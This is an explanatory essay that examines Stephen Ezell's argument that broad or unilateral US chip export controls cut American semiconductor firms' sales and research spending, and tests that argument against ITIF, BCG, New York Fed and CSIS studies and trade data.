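# Stephen Ezell on what chip export controls cost American semiconductor firms

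## What does Stephen Ezell argue about chip export controls?

Stephen Ezell is a trade and innovation analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy. Since 2019 he has argued that the United States should use export controls sparingly on advanced technology, especially computer chips. He argues that when controls are broad, or when the United States applies them alone, American chip firms lose sales to foreign competitors. The firms then have less revenue to spend on the research that keeps them ahead.

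ITIF's staff page, *Stephen Ezell*, lists him as executive vice president for global innovation policy. He previously worked at the NASDAQ stock exchange and cofounded Peer Insight, a consultancy that studied innovation in service industries. Chips are one of several subjects he covers, and much of what he published in mid-2026 was about medicines. ITIF's supporters include corporations, and it has done commissioned work connected to the chip industry, including, according to ITIF (2023), the "readiness assessment" that the American and Indian semiconductor trade associations had agreed to carry out. Chip firms make much the same case against controls on their own behalf, so each step of Ezell's argument deserves checking.

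### Who makes chips, and who may sell them to China

"Fabless" firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no factories. Foundries manufacture other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC. Intel, Samsung and Micron both design and manufacture chips. All of the manufacturers depend on a few equipment makers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon.

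American firms are strong in design and equipment and much weaker in manufacturing. In *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, Ezell (2024) put American firms' share of world chip sales in 2023 at 50.2 percent and Chinese firms' share at 7.2 percent. The share of the world's chips made in the United States fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021.

An export control is a rule that bans the sale of an item abroad, or requires the seller to get a government licence first, for reasons of security or foreign policy. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls on chips. Besides lists of controlled goods, it maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. It also uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign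 firms make abroad with American technology. The rule can therefore cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan on American machines.

The present dispute goes back to the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018, in which Congress told the Bureau to identify "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security but were missing from existing control lists. Until then, controls had dealt mostly with weapons and their components. Ezell (2020), in *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*, read the new duty as an attempt to extend these controls to commercial technology. He said Congress's reason was that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" leaves no reliable way to tell a commercial use from a military one.

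The first big target was Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Trump administration put it on the Entity List in 2019, and then used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop foreign foundries from making its chips. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls on China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, the package contained new licence requirements, wider Foreign Direct Product Rules, and limits on what American citizens and firms could do for Chinese chipmakers.

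Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips, which the Bureau judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The administration therefore extended the controls to many more chips and machines in October 2023 and issued further updates in December 2024 and January 2025, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025). In January 2025 it also issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced AI chips with quotas for most countries. The second Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May, before firms had to comply. By early 2026 regulators were letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under conditional licences, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

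### The argument, premise by premise

Ezell's fullest account of chip economics is in ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021), which concerns Chinese subsidies rather than export controls. It starts with the high cost of developing a chip. Designing one for the 5 nanometre generation of manufacturing cost almost $550 million, compared with $300 million for the 7 nanometre generation before it, and a factory to make it cost about $20 billion. Once the factory is running, each additional chip costs little to make. Unit costs also fall with experience, by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles, according to one estimate Ezell cites.

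An example with invented numbers shows why this makes firms so sensitive to a lost market. Suppose a firm spends $550 million on a design and sells 10 million chips, each for $100 more than it costs to make. It takes in $1 billion over its production costs and has $450 million left after paying for the design. If it loses 36 percent of those sales, it takes in $640 million over its production costs and has $90 million left, four-fifths less than before. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, made this point in an ITIF statement on the October 2023 tightening, when he said that American firms would lose "the most profitable part of their market".

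Ezell's second premise is that this surplus pays for the next generation of chips. Profits from the 10 nanometre generation finance the 7 nanometre one, which finances the 5 nanometre one. A generation keeps its lead for only two to four years, so a firm that skips a round of investment falls behind quickly. As evidence, Ezell cites a correlation of 0.93 between the revenue of major chip firms and their research spending in the following year. This is weaker support than it looks, because big firms have both big revenues and big research budgets, so a figure near 1 is unsurprising. It doesn't show how much research a given firm cuts when it loses one market, since the firm might borrow or pay its shareholders less.

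Third, China is a large market for American chip firms. Sales to China brought them about $75 billion in 2018, or 36 percent of their revenue. The share was higher for some firms, at over 60 percent for Qualcomm and over 50 percent for Micron in the first four months of that year. Ezell still used the 36 percent figure in August 2024. It is best read as an upper limit on the share of revenue exposed to the controls, because it covers all chips and the controls cover only some. Also, about half of the chips that China imports leave again inside phones, computers and other goods. Ezell noted this in 2020, but to argue that China's trade deficit in chips does not justify self-sufficiency.

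Ezell's fourth premise is that if the United States alone forbids a sale and a firm elsewhere makes something comparable, the buyer goes to that firm. Trade analysts call this backfilling, and they call the condition for it foreign availability. He says American rules blocking sales of some noncritical high-performance computing systems led the countries concerned to start or speed up their own programmes, while other foreign suppliers picked up business. By then Chinese firms could already make the networking parts for very fast machines, so withholding the American parts achieved little. He finds the same reaction between two American allies. When Japan tightened licensing on three chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Korean manufacturers began to look for other suppliers and the South Korean government invested in domestic ones.

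The Foreign Direct Product Rule complicates this premise because it also binds foundries that rely on American machines, so they can't simply step in. Ezell recognised this in *When the Chips Are Down*, an essay with the technology and security analyst Jeffrey Bean, which noted that the action against Huawei took revenue from TSMC as well as from American firms (Bean and Ezell, 2021). Large-scale backfilling therefore requires either a rival that can do without American technology or exceptions from the US government.

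Ezell's last claim is that rivals will out-invest American firms. Revenue that moves abroad does pay for research abroad, but the size of the effect is less clear. By Ezell's figures, American chip firms spend 18.8 percent of revenue on research, European firms 15 percent and Chinese firms 7.6 percent. If those averages held for every extra dollar, moving $1 billion of sales from American to Chinese firms would cut American research by $188 million and add $76 million to Chinese research. At 2023 market shares, roughly a third of the world market would have to move from American to Chinese firms before the two groups spent the same amount on research. In a single product line, Chinese firms could catch up much sooner. Chinese firms also receive money from the state. SMIC's subsidies came to slightly over 40 percent of its revenue between 2014 and 2018. Subsidies make Chinese firms more dangerous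 rivals, but they also make those firms' research less dependent on any sales gained through American export controls.

### The same mechanism, with Beijing as the culprit

In *Moore's Law Under Attack*, Ezell describes how the Chinese government takes sales from established chip firms. He borrows a thought experiment from James Lewis of CSIS in which ten firms share the world market equally. China then uses subsidies to create two more, and each firm's share drops from 10 percent to about 8. Some of the original firms close and others cut costs, with research an obvious place to start. Unless the new firms are equally good at research, the industry innovates more slowly. Ezell estimates that without such Chinese policies there would be over 5,000 more American chip patents a year.

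Ezell applies the same accounting to both governments, so his argument against export controls is not a plea for leniency towards China. The argument has a difficulty, though, because his own reporting shows that American firms would have lost some of the revenue even without American controls. China's national chip plan of 2014 aimed to eliminate the country's trade deficit in chips by 2030. In early 2024 Chinese officials told the largest telecoms carriers to phase out foreign processors from their core networks by 2027, and the government has pressed carmakers to buy local chips. The controls therefore cost American firms only the revenue they would otherwise have kept, for as long as they would have kept it.

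### His tests for a justified control

Ezell told Bloomberg, in a remark that ITIF reposted, that export controls are "not an unalloyed good". He developed his tests for them in response to the 2018 Act. In May 2019 he and his ITIF colleague Caleb Foote published *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy*, in which they estimated that such controls could cost American firms between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years. In ITIF's 2019 press release, Ezell urged "extreme caution" in choosing what to control. He and Foote recommended targeting specific military technologies as narrowly as possible and acting together with other countries.

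A narrow target is thus the first test. The 2020 report took three more from the 2019 one and applied them to chips:

- No foreign availability. American firms should be free to sell whatever is "on a technical par" with what foreign competitors already offer.
- Agreement among allies. The United States should "eschew" unilateral controls and build a plurilateral system, meaning one that a small group of countries with chip industries agree on.
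- Removal. The government should control an emerging technology only while the United States is its exclusive source, and should lift the control when that ends.

Each test follows from the economics. A control on something the buyer can get elsewhere costs the seller revenue and denies the buyer nothing, and a control that stays in place after the American lead ends has the same effect. Two of the tests are hard to reconcile, however. If only the United States has a technology, there are no other producers to agree with, so any control on it will be unilateral. Ezell most likely tolerates a unilateral control during a period of real American monopoly and wants agreement among the producers in every other case, though he doesn't spell this out.

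Ezell proposes a smaller group to work alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. Wassenaar requires unanimity, lets each member apply the lists as it sees fit, and moves so slowly that a technology has often changed by the time it is listed. Ezell names Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as partners in the new group, which would agree on what the threat is, write common descriptions of the goods to control, and license exports on common terms. He admits that most of these partners would first have to change their laws, which gave them no authority to impose controls outside the established international regimes. He also wants Congress to fund a State Department programme that helps other governments modernise their export control systems.

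America's allies have only partly matched its export controls. The Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines, but CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes allied controls as generally narrower than American ones. Japan, for example, requires licences for 23 types of technology, keeps no equivalent of the Entity List, and does not single out China.

### The controls he accepts

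Ezell assesses the controls that began in October 2022 in his August 2024 report. He describes a balance between keeping advanced technology away from the security apparatus of foreign competitors and protecting the sales that pay for American research. He thinks Washington has leaned too far toward the first and has made controls its "go-to tool". He still favors controls, but he wants them either to be strict and cover a few products, the "small garden, high wall" formula, or to concentrate on "chokepoint technologies" such as chipmaking equipment.

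Chipmaking equipment comes close to passing Ezell's own tests. Bean and Ezell wrote in 2021 that three countries, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, dominate the tools and design software for advanced chips. ASML led in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, with machines that cost about $150 million each. An analyst whom Ezell quotes in 2024 says that the best Chinese machinery makes chips at 28 nanometres, while the leading equipment reaches 2. China has no other suppliers to turn to, so the three governments can close the market if they agree to. Bean and Ezell expected that blocking the machines would severely hamper Chinese foundries but also hurt sales at American, Japanese and European toolmakers, so endorsing the control means accepting that it is sometimes worth losing revenue.

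Ezell also grants that controls have affected their targets. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, used TSMC's factories until October 2023, when the United States put it on the Entity List and asked TSMC to stop making its chips. The controls "certainly slowed" Biren, he writes, although it has since turned to SMIC and analysts expect it to remain a serious competitor.

Ezell wants Washington to continue its "strong use" of the Entity List, above all against Chinese companies responsible for egregious theft of intellectual property. These listings are meant to punish and deter theft rather than address military risk, so it matters little whether foreign suppliers offer the same products. His example is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker that American prosecutors charged in 2018 with stealing trade secrets from Micron. It is a poor example because a federal judge acquitted the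 company in February 2024, six months before the report came out.

Ezell also rejects one of the most popular arguments on his own side. Critics of the controls often say that they drove China to build its own chip industry, which he calls a "canard". In 2014 China adopted a national chip plan that called for at least $150 billion in subsidies, and in 2015 it set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025. Both came before the first Trump administration began to restrict the sector. He does allow "some evidence" that the controls have since added urgency to the Chinese effort. His evidence of harm to American suppliers comes from a New York Fed study, which found that they lost Chinese customers without finding replacements elsewhere. He expects the government to keep using controls, but concludes that it must "tread very cautiously" in doing so.

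### His position in 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced a 25 percent tariff on a limited set of advanced AI chips passing through the United States to China. In a statement published by ITIF (2026), Ezell opposed tariffs as a way to rebuild American chipmaking but credited this one with "restraint" because it spared the chips that American industry uses. He said wider semiconductor tariffs would be "the wrong direction". He did not discuss how the tariff affects the margin on American sales to China, though by his own account that margin funds the industry's research.

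Ezell and three colleagues published a longer report in March, so not every claim in it can safely be attributed to him. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) offer over 100 recommendations for slowing China's advance. Many are severe, such as blacklisting certain Chinese universities and banning Chinese funding of American university research, but none calls for ending chip sales. Atkinson and colleagues favour moving production out of China but oppose "sales decoupling", arguing that every yuan an American firm earns in China is one that a Chinese firm does not.

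They also explain why the Cold War is a poor model. China can make substitutes, often very good ones, while the Soviet Union mostly could not. China's share of the world economy is about twice what the Soviet Union's was in the early 1970s, so staying out of its market costs more. The Western allies coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc through COCOM, a committee of up to 17 countries, but today they have only informal arrangements. Nobody worried during the Cold War that Soviet firms would take world markets from American ones.

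Their main example is Huawei, where they say the controls "backfired". Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024, and the company built its own operating system and replaced thousands of foreign components. These figures show that the controls failed to cripple Huawei, but not how large it would have grown without them, and the authors say it had been preparing for such a cut-off since 2012. They also claim that the controls accelerated Huawei's innovation, which goes further than Ezell went in 2024, when he allowed only that there was "some evidence" of added urgency.

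Ezell's test for a new control has also become stricter. In 2020 he asked whether a technology was exclusively American. In 2026 he and his coauthors argued that the Commerce Department should block a sale only if it is "certain" that China cannot get something similar at home or from a third country. They also called for a modern COCOM aimed at China and tougher action against middlemen who smuggle controlled goods.

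## How much do ITIF's models say American firms would lose?

ITIF analysts quantified Ezell's argument in 2019 and 2025. Both times, the size of the estimated loss followed almost directly from how much trade they assumed the controls would stop.

In the 2019 report, Ezell and Foote looked at emerging technologies that the Commerce Department was considering controlling, in fields from biotechnology to robotics. They assumed that controls would cut the affected industries' exports by 5, 10 or 20 percent. A 5 percent cut gives a loss of $14.1 billion over five years and 18,000 jobs, and a 20 percent cut gives a loss of $56.3 billion and 74,000 jobs. Dividing either dollar loss by its percentage gives about $282 billion, presumably what those industries would otherwise have exported over the period. The estimates differ because the assumed cuts differ, and they don't predict how large the cut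 would be. According to ITIF, that depends on how restrictive the controls turn out to be, and in 2019 the government was still drafting them.

### From lost sales to lost research

ITIF's estimate for chips came in November 2025. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a "decoupling", meaning a partial or complete end to American chip sales to China, whichever government causes it. Trelysa Long is a policy analyst at ITIF. She thanks Ezell for his guidance, but the estimates are hers. Her data come mostly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip firms' trade group, and her central calculation for 2024 has three steps:

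- World chip sales of $630.5 billion × China's 24 percent of demand = $151.3 billion of chips bought by China.
- $151.3 billion × the 50.7 percent that American firms supply = $76.7 billion of American sales to China.
- $76.7 billion × 17.7 percent = $13.6 billion of research.

The 17.7 percent is the American industry's research intensity, the share of revenue it spends on research and development. American firms spent $56.2 billion on research in 2024. Losing China would cut that total by 24 percent, because China supplies 24 percent of American chip revenue and Long assumes research would fall in proportion to revenue.

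Long estimates job losses the same way. The industry had about 345,000 American employees in 2024, or one for roughly every $920,000 of revenue, so $76.7 billion in lost sales would mean over 80,000 fewer jobs. SIA estimates that each chip job supports 5.7 others, which adds almost 500,000. Long assumed that jobs would fall in proportion to sales because she could not determine how strongly hiring responds to sales. The estimate for supported jobs also doesn't account for people who would find other work.

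Besides full decoupling, Long modeled three milder scenarios, in which American firms lose 50, 25 or 10 percent of their Chinese sales. The 10 percent scenario represents Entity List restrictions alone.

| | Entity List (10 percent) | 25 percent | 50 percent | Full decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost, first year | $7.7bn | $19.2bn | $38.4bn | $76.7bn |
| Research lost, first year | about $1bn | about $3bn | about $7bn | about $14bn |
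| Chip jobs lost, first year | over 8,000 | about 20,000 | over 40,000 | over 80,000 |
| Sales lost, year five | $8.4bn | $20.9bn | $41.8bn | $83.6bn |
| Research lost, year five | $1.5bn | $3.8bn | $7.6bn | $15.3bn |
| Sales lost, year ten | $9.1bn | $22.8bn | $45.5bn | $91.1bn |
| Research lost, year ten | $1.7bn | $4.2bn | $8.3bn | $16.6bn |
| American share of world sales, year five | 46.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 37.8% |
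| American share of world sales, year ten | 47.1% | 45.8% | 43.7% | 39.5% |

Without decoupling, Long expects American firms to hold 48 percent of the world market in both later years. By year ten, full decoupling would eliminate almost 120,000 chip jobs and over 650,000 other jobs.

### Who takes the lost sales

Long assumes that foreign firms replace every chip American firms would have sold. For each type of chip, she removes the United States from the world market and divides the lost sales among the other countries in proportion to their current shares. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. Mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, or 12 percent of the total. Ezell says Chinese firms spend 7.6 percent of their revenue on research, and at that rate the extra sales would add about $0.7 billion to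 Chinese research spending.

If the United States acts alone, Chinese buyers keep getting chips and most of the money goes to American allies. This is a strong argument against broad unilateral controls, but it gives less support to the fear that Chinese firms will use the lost American revenue to overtake their American rivals, at least at first.

A plurilateral control would work differently. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms take 81 percent of the lost sales in Long's calculation, and most of their governments are on Ezell's list of partners. If all these firms stopped selling to China, Chinese firms would have to fill nearly the whole gap. Chinese firms sold $28 billion of chips worldwide in 2024, against Chinese demand of $151 billion, so they would need to grow about fivefold. China would go short of chips, which is the purpose of a control. But the American firms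 would still lose their $77 billion, and the allied firms would lose their Chinese sales too. Agreement among allies makes a control more effective and stops allied rivals from profiting by it, but it doesn't restore the revenue that pays for American research, and it leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

South Korea's large gain also depends on Long's assumption that American firms supply 50.7 percent of every type of chip China buys, though she notes that the share varies. In memory chips, American firms have only about 25 percent of the world market, and South Korean firms dominate the rest. If American firms' share of each product in China matched their share worldwide, the total loss would barely change, at about $73 billion, but South Korea's gain would fall to around $13 billion, less than the EU's or Taiwan's.

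### What the calculation leaves out

Long describes full decoupling as hypothetical and says that the United States has "only implemented a limited set of export controls", so the $77 billion is not an estimate of what existing controls cost. In her Entity List scenario, which is closer to actual policy, the research loss is about 2 percent. But she assumed that scenario's 10 percent cut, just as Ezell and Foote had assumed theirs. Beijing would also cause some of the decoupling. Long gives the example of Micron, which planned to stop supplying server chips to China after the Chinese government banned its products from critical infrastructure in 2023.

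Long also assumes that Washington does not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, though in practice it does. With the rule in force, American firms would still lose $77 billion in sales, but foreign firms would gain less and China would get fewer chips than her figures show.

Long thinks holding research intensity constant is conservative, because firms usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. That may be right, since losing a market reduces profits proportionally more than revenue. But the calculation doesn't account for firms that find other money to protect their research.

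The most important omission is the last step of Ezell's argument, in which less research leads to worse products, lower sales and still less research. Long describes this spiral in her text but leaves it out of her calculations. In her projection of full decoupling, the American share of world sales recovers from 37.8 percent in year five to 39.5 percent in year ten. This is because she projects each series from its own past growth. The lost Chinese sales grow by about 1.7 percent a year and the world market by about 5.6 percent, so the lost sales become a smaller share of the market.

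The same method produces an odd baseline in which American firms' share of the Chinese market falls from 50.7 percent to about 31 percent by year five, even with no decoupling. This happens because Long assumes that China's share of world demand will return to its ten-year average, which her results imply is about 32 percent, while American sales there grow slowly. The fall is a side effect of combining averages from different periods and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

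### A market that outgrew the projection

Long's figures imply a world chip market of about $828 billion in year five, which is 2029. The market was nearly that big in 2025, when revenue reached $809 billion according to Gartner (2026), a technology research firm. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone were $517.7 billion, according to SIA figures reported in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry body that collects shipment data, now expects sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Both forecasts are far above the market of about $1.09 trillion that Long's figures imply for year ten.

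Her dollar amounts are therefore out of date, but tripling them all would be a mistake, because much of the growth is in memory, where American firms are weakest. Gartner expected memory to bring in $837 billion in 2026, more than half of all chip revenue. WSTS's spring forecast, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond $1.5T 2026* (2026), puts that year's sales growth at around 250 percent for memory, 37 percent for logic chips and 10 percent for analog chips. A firm whose sales elsewhere are growing this fast can lose its Chinese sales and still have more to spend on research than it had in 2024, although less than if it had kept them.

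### The Boston Consulting Group's forecast

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, an earlier study by Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), did include the spiral. SIA commissioned the 2020 study, so the firms with the most to lose from controls paid for it, though BCG says that it alone is responsible for the conclusions. Varas and Varadarajan divided the market into 32 product lines and checked whether Chinese buyers had alternative suppliers for each one. They found that 73 percent of Chinese demand in 2018 was for products with established suppliers outside the United States, but only 5 percent was for products with established Chinese suppliers. Long's assumption of complete replacement is therefore too strong for about a quarter of the market, including the main processors in computers.

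The forecasts cover three to five years. If the United States kept the Entity List as it then stood, American firms would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16 percent of their revenue. If it banned all sales to Chinese customers, they would lose 18 points of market share and 37 percent of revenue. Under the ban, research spending would fall by at least $12 billion, or 30 percent, and by as much as 60 percent if firms cut further to protect shareholders' returns.

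The first scenario is much worse than Long's Entity List scenario, although the policy is similar. Varas and Varadarajan expected American firms to lose over half of their Chinese business, compared with 10 percent in Long's scenario. Only $8 billion of the $36 billion loss they estimated comes from sales that the government forbids. Another $19 billion comes from Chinese companies that may still buy American chips but switch suppliers in case they are restricted next, and $8 billion comes from the research spiral. Long leaves out both the switching and the research spiral. Such caution among customers is plausible, but the $19 billion figure depends on the assumption that they would move at least half of their American purchases wherever a well-established rival exists.

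The spiral adds 30 to 40 percent to the losses in China. Added to Long's $77 billion, it would bring the total to between $100 billion and $107 billion, or about a third of American chip revenue in 2024. The consultants also assumed this feedback, scaling it to each product's research intensity. Their best historical evidence is from telecoms equipment. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lost 45 percent of their revenue between 2000 and 2005 but kept spending 12 percent of revenue on research, so their research budgets fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. European competitors eventually bought all three. The case shows that falling sales can reduce research and that the damage can last. But those sales fell because the dot-com bubble burst, which hurt demand across the industry, whereas an export control shifts sales from one country's firms to another's.

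The BCG study's forecast has been too pessimistic so far. It projected that the American share of the world market would fall to 40 percent within a few years if restrictions stayed as they were. Washington tightened them considerably, yet the share was 50.4 percent in 2024, slightly above the 48 percent of 2018. It might have been even higher without controls. BCG also expected China's industrial policy to take 2 to 5 percentage points from American firms even with no restrictions, and that loss has not appeared in the worldwide share either.

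### Why China is 36 percent of American sales in one count and 24 in another

Ezell says that China provides 36 percent of American chip firms' revenue, while Long's figures imply 24 percent. Most of the difference arises because Ezell's figure is for 2018 and Long's are for 2024. American firms sold $75 billion to China in 2018, out of about $208 billion in total, and $77 billion out of $318 billion in 2024. Their sales to China barely changed, while their sales everywhere else grew by about 80 percent.

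The figures also depend on what counts as a Chinese sale. Varas and Varadarajan put American sales to China in 2018 at $49 billion, or 22 percent of revenue, counting only chips for devices that Chinese companies sell. By that measure, Chinese demand was $109 billion. The more common figure of about $160 billion also included chips for foreign products assembled in China, such as Apple's iPhones. Ezell's $75 billion almost certainly uses the wider count. It would be 69 percent of the narrower market, far above the 45 percent share that Varas and Varadarajan estimated for American firms, but it is 47 percent of the wider one. Long takes her 24 percent from SIA without saying which sales it counts, so a change of measure may explain part of the fall since 2018.

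The narrower count is a better guide to what a ban on sales to Chinese companies would cost, because Apple can assemble phones in another country and keep buying American chips. Even on the wider count, 36 percent is too high for recent years. It would put $114 billion of American firms' 2024 revenue at risk, about 50 percent more than Long's estimate for a complete ban.

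## Have the controls reduced American firms' sales and research so far?

American firms lost revenue when Washington blacklisted their Chinese customers. The loss was almost 9 percent in the most careful study. The evidence on research is mixed. Some studies find fewer patents at affected firms, but the biggest chip companies have raised their research budgets quickly.

### What a blacklisting costs American suppliers

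The New York Fed study that Ezell cites covers all industries, though most of the affected firms make electronics or industrial machinery. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a database of supply relationships to find American firms that sold to Chinese companies on the Entity List and two related Commerce Department lists. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after. The company accounts cover 655 firms, 126 of them affected, between 2007 and 2022.

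After a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison firms. Operating profit dropped by about a quarter of its average level. Banks gave them fewer term loans, charged higher interest margins and wanted repayment sooner. Their share prices fell 2.5 percent within 20 days, after adjustment for wider market movements. That decline cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers in that part of the study about $130 billion. The total reflects what investors expected the firms to lose over many years, so it isn't comparable to the $77 billion of annual sales in ITIF's forecast of full decoupling.

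The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the three years after a listing. Their number of American customers stayed about the same, and they gained no significant share of customers in Europe or allied Asian countries. They also lost business in China that the listings did not forbid. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. The Boston Consulting Group had predicted that unlisted Chinese buyers would leave as a precaution. Crosignani and colleagues suspect that American sellers were cautious too, because they feared that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on to a listed one.

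The way the authors selected cases may make the losses look somewhat larger. When a Chinese customer was added to the lists several times, they kept the case only if the first listing had also hurt the supplier's share price most. This filter removed 17 of the 156 cases, and the results without it are similar but noisier. A bigger limitation is that the accounts end in 2022, so they show the effects of Washington listing particular companies but offer very little evidence about the controls on China as a whole that began that October.

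The study also leaves out research spending, which is central to Ezell's argument. Capital spending did not fall significantly, but it covers buildings and machines. Company accounts treat most research as a running cost, and much of it is salaries. The job cuts may or may not have included researchers.

Newer work suggests that losses also spread beyond the restricted sales under other kinds of export control. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected firms later exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

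For the country-wide chip controls, the best evidence comes from trade data. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly exports from the United States and six other economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared controlled products going to China with the same products going elsewhere and with uncontrolled chip-related products going to China. In their preferred estimate, American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, although the result is barely statistically significant even by a lenient standard. Customs data record where a chip was shipped from, so a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes counts as Taiwanese. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about 26 percent, and American designers probably bore some of that loss.

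Defenders of the controls accept that they reduce American firms' sales. In *Back & Forth 5*, two CSIS experts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, debated Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. Girishankar and Borman said that the relevant measure is how American firms stand against their competitors, not the lost sales. They see the worst outcome as a foreign rival making the sale anyway and helping China reach the frontier sooner. Ezell fears the same outcome, but his argument that lost revenue is itself harmful holds only if the firms do less research or do it less well as a result.

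### Research budgets and patents

Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow at CSIS, found "no substantial evidence" of that effect. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip firms, in September 2024. Schumacher read their earnings calls to see which firms had reported being affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019 or the controls of October 2022, and used the rest as a comparison group. He then compared the two years before each event with the two years after.

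| | Affected firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent figures for the second event were not yet available, because applications stay unpublished for 18 months.

The comparison for 2022 could hardly have detected harm from the controls. Washington restricted the chips and machines used for AI just before demand for them rose sharply, so the firms that lost Chinese sales also gained the most from the boom. Schumacher offers this as one explanation of his result. If the controls reduced the affected firms' research spending by 5 percent, that spending would have grown by 77 percent without them, rather than the actual 68 percent. In either case, it would have grown faster than other firms' spending.

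The 2019 comparison is more informative because it came before the AI boom. Research grew equally fast in both groups, which is some evidence against the idea that listing one major customer greatly affected the biggest chip firms. But two years is a short time to test whether firms fall behind over successive generations of chips. The sample also includes only firms that were still prominent in 2024, so it would miss any that had dropped out of the index. Schumacher adds that no company in his sample told investors that controls had reduced its innovation, but executives use earnings calls to reassure investors and have little reason to volunteer this.

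Studies of patents at a wider range of firms, however, suggest that the controls have reduced American suppliers' innovation. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched affected firms with similar unaffected ones and found that the Entity List reduced innovation at American suppliers while raising it at the blacklisted Chinese firms. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, followed 160 publicly traded American suppliers. Share prices fell by 2.93 percent around an addition to the Entity List, close to the New York Fed figure, and both innovation output and financial performance declined afterwards. They measured innovation by patents, later citations of those patents, and the patents' estimated market value.

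These results could fit with Schumacher's if large chip firms protect their research when they lose a customer and other suppliers do not. Lost revenue also need not be the cause of a fall in patents. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that patent output fell at American firms with Chinese collaborators after sanctions in their field. A firm that loses a research partner may produce fewer inventions even if its budget is unchanged. The controls would then be harming research in a way that selling more chips would not fix.

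Ezell's argument also concerns what rivals do, and the evidence that they do more research is stronger. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials removed 18 of the draft rule's 77 product categories after a review, so the paper could compare Chinese importers of the controlled goods with Chinese importers of the removed goods. Among importers of the controlled goods, research spending rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

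Suppliers in third countries did little to replace the American goods in this case. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by about 90 percent from the United States and by 55 percent from the whole world. This may be partly because the review had considered whether other countries sold the same items, so the goods on the final list were probably harder to replace. That criterion was close to Ezell's own test of foreign availability. Chinese research still rose, so a control can pass his test and yet encourage the rivals he worries about. Liu and colleagues did not measure how research changed at the American exporters.

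### Chipmaking equipment

Equipment makers showed no clear losses up to 2024, though they should have been among the easiest places to see them, since they sell to the Chinese factories that Washington most wants to hold back. Gregory Allen found in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. ASML and the two leading Japanese toolmakers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than elsewhere.

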